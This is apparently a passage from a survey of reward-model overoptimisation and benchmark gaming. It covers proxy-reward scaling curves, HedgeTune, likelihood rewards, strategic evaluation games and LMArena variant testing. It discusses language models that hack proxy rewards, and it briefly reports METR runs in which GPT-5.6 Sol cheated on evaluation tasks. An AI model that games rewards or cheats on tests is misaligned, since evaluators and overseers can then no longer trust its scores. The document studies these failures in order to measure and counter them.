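The choice of penalty matters most for diabetes, where giving slightly less insulin at each step greatly changes the patient's glucose level over many steps. Such small changes barely increase a penalty on individual actions. A chatbot that writes one answer has no later steps, so penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancy, and $\chi^2$ has only a small advantage over KL. The figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who cannot measure the true reward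 could not reliably choose. The chatbot has no entry in the last row because even the larger reward model could be hacked with enough optimisation.

### Overoptimisation curves

Developers ran into this problem soon after they began using evaluation metrics as rewards. In 2016, researchers at Google used reinforcement learning to refine a translation system, with a score closely related to BLEU as the reward. The system's BLEU score for English to French rose, but human ratings of its translations hardly changed.

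Measuring such effects in detail requires many human judgments at every stage of training. Because these are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score during training. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

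With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the rate at which optimisation erodes it. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at $d=2$ (4 nats, or about the best of 148 answers), and the whole gain would be gone at $d=4$ (16 nats). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

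Normally distributed, independent noise cannot produce these curves, because it slows the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the proxies also had other kinds of error.

Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Overoptimisation was therefore no worse in the more capable model, although the experiment compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

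The widely used KL penalty ended training sooner but did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so stopping the run early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same improvement, so a limit on KL divergence that suits one method may not suit the other.

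Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods overoptimise too. When GPT-4 judged quality, the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

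### Reward-model accuracy and the resulting policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it orders as people do. If quality and error are both normal and independent, accuracy determines everything about the result of optimisation, because it is tied to the correlation by

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 67 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, 75 per cent to 0.71, and 90 per cent to 0.95. Two reward models with the same accuracy should then produce equally good policies.

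Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a language model against the proxy and measured how much of the improvement available from the true reward the language model achieved.

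| Optimisation method | Spearman correlation of accuracy with policy quality | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ sampling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Wen and colleagues understate the correlation of 0.75 between reward-model accuracy and policy performance by calling it weak, but policies whose reward models were about equally accurate still performed very differently. Optimisation caused almost no decline in true reward under any proxy when one model defined the true reward, but a clear decline under nearly all proxies when another model did, although the accuracies were similar.

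The link may be weaker outside this experiment. All ten reward models came from the same starting model and differed mainly in random labelling errors. Reward models for actual products can also differ in their systematic errors, such as a preference for length or confidence, which an optimiser can exploit more easily than random ones.

Part of the difficulty is that an average over all pairs weights every comparison equally, though some matter little for a particular optimiser. Accuracy on pairs with one middling and one poor answer best predicted the outcome of best-of-$n$ sampling. For reinforcement learning, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs with one very good and one middling answer, probably because the model soon produces few poor answers during training. The kind of prompt also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with policy quality on mathematics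 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.61 for best-of-$n$ sampling.

A better test set helps a little. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-$n$ sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning, but these gains are about the size of the uncertainty in the estimates. For a fixed number of answers, collecting more answers per prompt was generally better than collecting more prompts, though with a limited budget for human comparisons the advantage soon shrank or disappeared.

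### Stopping at the peak

If true reward peaks and then falls as a metric is optimised, a developer can try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-$n$ sampling and similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stricter. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls this the "inevitability of reward hacking", which overstates the result, since hacking is only one of the four possibilities. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer who finds a peak need not look for a second, higher one.

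The calculation uses each answer's percentile $u$ on the proxy, from 0 to 1. The highest percentile among $n$ random answers has density $nu^{n-1}$, so if answers at percentile $u$ have an average true reward of $r_t(u)$, best-of-$n$ sampling yields

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Suppose $r_t(u)=u-u^{200}$. True reward then rises with the proxy until about the 97th percentile and falls sharply above it, as it might if the highest scores came from exploits. The integral is $n/(n+1)-n/(n+200)$. One random answer has an expected reward of 0.50, and the best of 14 has 0.87, the maximum for any $n$. The best of 100 has 0.66, and the best of 1,000 has only 0.17, far worse than choosing at random.

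Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, estimates $r_t(u)$ from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores, then solves for the point where the derivative is zero. It can also tune *soft* best-of-$n$ sampling, in which an answer with proxy score $r$ is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. The choice is nearly random when $\lambda$ is small and is nearly always the highest-scoring answer when $\lambda$ is large. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the sample size at random. It closely approximates the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but needs no training and has only one parameter to tune.

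In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top few per cent. Even when that share was 5 per cent, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary sampling, from around 50 sampled answers onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on an established reward model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some proxies, true reward rose to a clear peak and then fell, and tuning $\lambda$ avoided the decline. Others conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best setting was to ignore the proxy altogether.

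HedgeTune works only if the developer can obtain true scores for a sample of answers. Human raters or an expensive model could supply these once, and the cheaper proxy would then score the answers to each new prompt. But the calibration applies to only one model and one proxy, so the developer would have to repeat it if either changed. It also has no obvious equivalent in reinforcement learning, where the model changes at every step and starts producing answers that the sample did not contain.

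### Training on the likelihood of a reference

GPPM scores a review by how probable it makes a second review of the same paper. Several recent training methods use a similar reward. The model writes out its reasoning, and the developer measures the probability the model then assigns to a reference answer. This removes the need for a program that checks answers, which is hard to write outside mathematics and code.

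*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents VeriFree, a method that uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward. Suppose that, after a given piece of reasoning, a model would give the right answer 30 per cent of the time. A checker would return a reward of 1 for 30 per cent of the model's answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree would return 0.3 every time. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, both methods give the same average reward, but VeriFree's training signal is less noisy.

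Plain probability works poorly as a reward for longer references, because multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number. If a model assigns each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole text is about $4\times10^{-20}$. Better reasoning that raised each probability to 0.82 would multiply this by 140, but the reward would still be practically zero. The logarithm would rise by a measurable 4.9 nats. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several such rewards on mathematics and on long answers that no program can check. Log-probability was the only reward that performed well in every setting. Models trained with rewards based on plain probability, including VeriFree's, did not improve on long answers.

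*RLPR* (2025) also reports that rewards based on the product of token probabilities vary widely and react too strongly to small differences in wording, such as synonyms. For example, if nine tokens in a ten-token reference have a probability of 0.9 and an unexpected synonym has 0.01, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.57. RLPR therefore uses the ordinary average of the token probabilities, which is 0.81 in this example, so one synonym lowers the reward less. But unlike the log score, this average is not proper, because a forecaster can sometimes raise it by exaggerating confidence in the most likely word.

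These results show that the likelihood of a reference can work as a training signal, but they do not test whether GPPM resists manipulation. GPPM uses a separate, fixed language model to predict the reference, whereas in these experiments the model being trained makes the prediction. Its reward can therefore also rise because it has learned how reference answers are usually phrased, even if its reasoning has not improved. Subtracting the reference's initial log-probability, as GEM does, would remove part of this effect if the developer recalculated that log-probability as the model changed.

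### Learning from peers

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to peer prediction, since it uses neither correct answers nor human labels. Three small language models from different developers answer a mathematics question in turn, each after reading the earlier answers. The last answer is treated as the group's joint answer. The method calculates a score $r_i$ for each earlier answer as GEM-S does, with the question as the synopsis and the group's answer as the reference. The probabilities come from the model that wrote the earlier answer.

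The method is not designed to maximise this quantity. It trains each model on its own answer with a weight of $1/(1+e^{r_i/3})$. An answer that raises the log-probability of the group's answer by 3 nats therefore gets a weight of 0.27, while one that lowers it by 3 nats gets 0.73. The models swap places before every pass through the data, and the last model trains on the group's answer.

After five passes, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points on one set of problems, 2.2 on a second and 4.3 on a third. Larger models made similar gains. Feng and colleagues report that the improvement levels off with further passes, and that ordinary self-training and majority voting do not explain it.

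It is less clear why the weights help. Feng and colleagues say that large updates push a disagreeing model towards the group's answer. But training on an answer makes it more probable, so the formula as printed most strongly reinforces the answers that disagree with the group. The benefit may come mainly from reading other models' answers and from each model's turns in last place. In any case, a method that gives less weight to answers with more shared information gives a model no incentive to inflate its score.

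None of these training runs directly tests the claim that mutual-information metrics resist manipulation. The likelihood methods and Feng and colleagues' experiment have different goals. A direct test would train one language model to write reviews that score well on the statement-level metric, train a second copy on an LLM judge's ratings, and have experts compare the results at several stages. If the theory holds in practice, expert ratings should rise with the statement-level score for longer than with the judge's ratings. The experiment would also show whether the model learns to exploit the metric by collecting minor details from the paper, which the fixed alterations did not test.

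Experts would be needed because an automatic check can share the faults of the training reward. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026), a survey of image generators, points out that researchers often evaluate optimised images with automated scores that make similar assumptions to the training objective, so the scores and the objective can both improve without users liking the images more. The experiments on overoptimisation have a related limitation, since nearly all of them treat another model's scores as the truth.

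### Three values for one model

Optimisation can also make a measurement hard to interpret even when the developer never trained on the metric itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

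## When the optimiser is a developer facing a benchmark

A company that wants a high benchmark score decides which skills to train its models for and which finished model to submit, while a training process makes neither choice. Either choice can raise the score without making the company's products more useful, even if nobody has leaked the benchmark's answers.

### Training on the test task

Machine-learning benchmarks traditionally came with a fixed training set that every competitor had to use. Benchmarks for language models usually supply only test questions, and developers choose their own training data. A developer who trains on those questions is *training on the test set*. In 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt described a subtler practice, *training on the test task*, in which a developer prepares a model for the kind of question used in a benchmark. The developer might collect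 thousands of new questions in the benchmark's format, or tune the model with feedback that resembles the benchmark's scoring.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that this practice is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often don't exclude it. It isn't necessarily cheating, since a model that has practised tax questions may really have become better at them. But the ranking depends partly on how much each model has practised, and the developer has less effort left for skills the benchmark omits, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers.

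### The evaluation game

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A *task* $f$ is anything that gives a model $\theta$ a score $f(\theta)$. Each task has a social relevance $\mu(f)$, which is its share of what people need from the model, and the shares sum to 1. The benefit to society is the weighted average score:

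$$u(\theta)=\sum_f \mu(f)\,f(\theta)$$

Neither player knows every task. The developer may know of tasks that the evaluator has never considered, such as safety tests built for internal use, but it doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score.
2. The developer sees these rules and chooses a model.
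3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, at random if the rules say so, and publishes the score.

The developer's payoff is the published score. The evaluator's payoff is $u(\theta)$, because the game assumes that the evaluator acts in society's interest.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, no other task affects the developer's payoff. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set, the developer can end up choosing a model that is worse for society than the best one available. They add a task outside the set that matters more than all the others together, and suppose that a model with a lower published score does best on it. The proof doesn't establish how large the loss is in practice. It may be small if the skills that raise the published score also help with other tasks.

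A made-up example illustrates the possible loss. Ten tasks matter equally, the developer has one unit of effort, and the score on each task is the square root of the effort spent on it.

| What the developer expects | Score on tasks 1–3 | Score on tasks 4–10 | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks 1–3 count | 0.58 | 0 | 0.17 |
| The test is one task, with a 60% chance that it is among tasks 1–3 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
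| The test is one task, and all ten are equally likely | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The developer does best on the first three tasks when it knows that only they count, and this is also when society benefits least.

### Choosing the test at random

Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep its tasks private, draw one at random after the developer has chosen a model, and score the model on that task alone. If the developer believes that task $f$ will come up with probability $\pi(f)$, its expected payoff is $\sum_f\pi(f)f(\theta)$. The developer therefore trains for the tasks it believes the evaluator might test, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

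How well this serves society depends on how closely the developer's beliefs match social relevance. If $\theta^*$ is the best model for society and $\theta^M$ is the developer's choice, the loss, or *regret*, satisfies

$$u(\theta^*)-u(\theta^M)\le 4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_f|\mu(f)-\pi(f)|$$

Here $B$ is the largest difference between any two models' scores on the same task. The regret is zero if the developer's beliefs match social relevance exactly. Regret is an average of score differences and cannot exceed $B$, so the bound is uninformative once the total variation distance reaches 1/4. In the middle row of the table, the distance is 0.3 and the bound allows a regret of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual regret is 0.05.

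A slightly different proof halves the bound. By the developer's own beliefs, $\theta^M$ is at least as good as $\theta^*$, so the regret is at most

$$\sum_f\big(\mu(f)-\pi(f)\big)\big(f(\theta^*)-f(\theta^M)\big)$$

The second factor is at most $B$ in absolute value, and the absolute values of the first factor add up to twice the total variation distance. The regret is therefore at most $2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\pi)$. This bound is informative up to a distance of 1/2.

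With random selection, the evaluator can still test only what it could test before. A developer prepares for tasks the evaluator does not know about only if it wrongly believes they might come up. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this requires the developer to overestimate the evaluator. A developer that learned the evaluator's full list of tasks, perhaps from a former employee, could ignore all others. With or without random selection, the developer makes no deliberate effort on tasks that neither side has thought of.

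### How repeated tests reveal the evaluator's choices

A score based on one random task is very noisy. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across $N$ available tasks, the average over $k$ random tasks has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

With a large pool and a $\sigma$ of 0.3, the standard deviation of the score is 0.3 for a one-task test and 0.1 for a nine-task test. But in the game, the developer sees the chosen tasks after each round, so it also learns more from larger tests about what the evaluator tends to choose.

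Suppose there are $F$ tasks in all, the developer's initial beliefs match social relevance, and it has seen $m$ tasks so far. The regret is then at most

$$\frac{4Bm}{m+F}$$

With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the bound is $0.36B$ after ten rounds and is uninformative from the 34th onward. With the tighter constant of 2, it is $0.18B$ after ten rounds and remains informative until the 100th.

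The formula gives the developer's initial beliefs the weight of $F$ observations, so after $m$ tasks a share $m/(m+F)$ of its beliefs comes from the evaluator's choices. Truong and colleagues' theorem, as stated, gives the initial beliefs the weight of one observation, although their proof uses $F$. With a weight of one, the first ten tasks would determine 10/11 of the developer's beliefs, and the bound would be useless after one round.

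The bound is pessimistic in another respect. If the evaluator's choices represented society's needs well, a developer who learned to predict those choices would be learning what society wants. The harm comes from gaps in the evaluator's coverage, so Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding tasks to fill them. New questions of the same kind make memorised answers less useful, but a developer can still specialise in that kind of question.

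In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator finds a gap in each round and moves a share $\rho$ of its selection probability to tasks near that gap. Users' complaints can help find gaps. If users encounter tasks at random and are more likely to complain about serious failures, their complaints will mostly concern the tasks that the benchmark neglects most. At $\rho=0.1$, the part of the bound that reflects the evaluator's original bias falls to 35 per cent of its starting value after ten rounds. They claim that such corrections can eventually restore alignment, but their proof leaves an error that disappears only if each correction covers all tasks evenly and all tasks matter equally.

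### A simulation based on MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested these predictions with data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They fitted a statistical model that uses eight underlying skills to explain the results of 48 language models on 13,542 questions. They then simulated a game with 400 tasks, in which the evaluator knew only four of the skills and could choose from 90 tasks. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

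The benefit to society stayed well below the maximum however many tasks the evaluator published. With random selection, the benefit ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.5, depending on the developer. It came close to the maximum when the developer knew about nearly all the skills and had plenty of tasks to practise on.

A second simulation ran the game for 200 rounds. Without corrections, the loss to society kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell. Depending on the number of tasks per round (1 to 64) and the correction rate (0 to 0.2), the total loss ranged from below 0.1 to about 8. The higher totals conflict with a separate chart of the loss per round, whose scale ends at 0.006 and would allow a total of only 1.2, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

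The worst combination was many tasks per round and slow correction. Truong and colleagues argue that many benchmarks work this way because they publish every task and rarely add new ones. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. It minimises the sum of the noise and the long-run loss:

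$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k}{\rho F+k}$$

For 400 tasks and $\sigma=\sqrt2$, the formula gives about 10 tasks at a correction rate of 0.01 and about 12 at a rate of 0.1. The best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. Truong and colleagues call the formula a serviceable design rule and note that a wide range of values does almost equally well at the higher rate, but the formula is too imprecise to settle how large a real test should be. It also weights one unit of variance in the score and one unit of lost benefit equally, which an evaluator may not accept.

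The experiment used only a simulated developer, which behaved as the theory assumes. The results therefore show how the trade-off works under those assumptions, but not whether real developers respond to private tests by training more broadly.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The case for random selection assumes that the developer knows what society needs and thinks the evaluator knows it too. Truong and colleagues point out that developers are often well informed, and mention OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But a company that helps pay for a benchmark may also learn what is in it, and private tests lose their advantage if the developer can predict them.

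The game also assumes that developers care only about the score, but real developers have customers, who may leave if a coding assistant with excellent benchmark results keeps breaking their software. That risk gives developers a reason to train for tasks outside the benchmark even when the evaluator has published all its questions. Customers are a weaker safeguard where they can't easily judge a model's work, or where its failures harm other people.

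An evaluator may not act in society's interest either. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of leaderboards whose operators hide parts of the evaluation. An operator that also sold training data, for example, might choose tasks on which its customers did well. Outsiders would find this hard to detect if the tasks were secret. In a separate paper, Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss the trade-off between public benchmarks, which anyone can inspect but developers can train on, and private ones, which require people to trust whoever runs them.

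### Competition for rank

Developers also care how their scores compare with their rivals'. Chen and colleagues model several developers who each receive a reward that depends on rank, minus the cost of benchmark-specific training. They look for a *Nash equilibrium* of this model, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first place is worth 100 points more than second, and the weaker developer can overtake the stronger with 18 points' worth of training. It does so, and the stronger developer trains a little to regain its lead. The weaker developer's training is now wasted, so it stops, and the stronger one no longer needs to train either. Both are back where they started, and the weaker developer again has a reason to overtake.

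Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists whenever overtaking some neighbour in the ranking costs a developer less than the higher rank is worth. The result depends on this condition, although they describe it as applying to current benchmarks in general. It also doesn't cover strategies in which developers randomise their effort. In any equilibrium that does exist, no developer does extra training, and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

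The proposed remedy is *tune-before-test*, in which the organiser trains every submitted model on the same task-specific data before evaluating it. Each further step of training improves a model less than the one before, so a developer must then spend much more to overtake a rival. If the organiser tunes the models enough, overtaking is no longer worth the cost.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without prior tuning, 18 additional training steps were enough for one model to overtake another. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, overtaking required at least 384,668 more. They extrapolated this figure from curves fitted to runs of up to 3,000 steps, so only its rough size is meaningful. The models also differed widely in size, whereas rivals at the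 top of a leaderboard may be almost equally good.

Tune-before-test is hard to apply to commercial models because the organiser must be able to train each one. Chen and colleagues add that it makes evaluation more expensive and can make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how quickly it learns. It also gives developers no reason to improve at tasks outside the benchmark.

### Submitting the best of several models

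Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, seems harder to game than a fixed test because users write their own prompts. They see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes, excluding ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many models privately and then choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

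To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies was noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that was a 95 per cent interval, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this error but not any real difference in how much voters liked two versions.

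LMArena disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report their own simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal of that simulation, puts the effect at a tenth of the claimed size and reports negligible differences among 50 identical submissions. It also argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. This criticism of the simulation is fair, but it does not undermine the evidence from the two different versions, because companies usually test models that differ.

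LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. This is true of scores that were high by luck, provided the new votes eventually outweigh the old. But a variant that voters really prefer will keep its advantage, which is misleading if Arena voters want different things from other users.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

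| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The gain did not carry over to academic questions, but a model can get better at conversation without learning more facts. The study would have needed conversations from outside the Arena to show that the improvement was useless elsewhere. Because a language model judged the answers, some of the gain may also come from a style that such judges prefer.

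Private testing also gives companies data for this kind of training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of all Arena data respectively, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. Old prompts are useful for training because users repeat them. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3 per cent of December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025. This resembles the leakage in Truong and colleagues' game, except that some developers see far more of the test than others.

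### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish the score of every model tested and let each company test no more than about three variants at a time. LMArena instead said that all companies could test multiple variants if it had the capacity. If a company tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as provisional until that model receives 2,000 new votes.

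A company can avoid this label by testing exactly ten variants, but at the noise level in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the best of ten identical models would still score about 16 points too high. The new votes may not remove all of the bias. If a score still includes 2,000 votes from private testing, another 2,000 would only halve the error caused by luck in the first 2,000.

LMArena also stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this ignores the main problem, because a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. The released model may also differ from the one voters rated. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality"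 that differed from the one available to users.

Under its policy of 8 September 2025, LMArena limits the leaderboard to generally available models and records changes to the scoring method in a public log. The availability rule should keep out special versions like Meta's, but a company can still release whichever of its variants Arena voters liked best.

Researchers proposed stronger measures in 2026. The organisers of an event at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, called for benchmarks that remain entirely private and change continually, arguing that developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Developers can still specialise, though, if they learn what kind of question to expect. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) suggests publishing benchmarks with a maximum score that a model should not legitimately exceed, so that a higher score is a strong sign of leaked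 answers or gaming. A developer who only practised the right kind of question could improve up to that limit without being detected.
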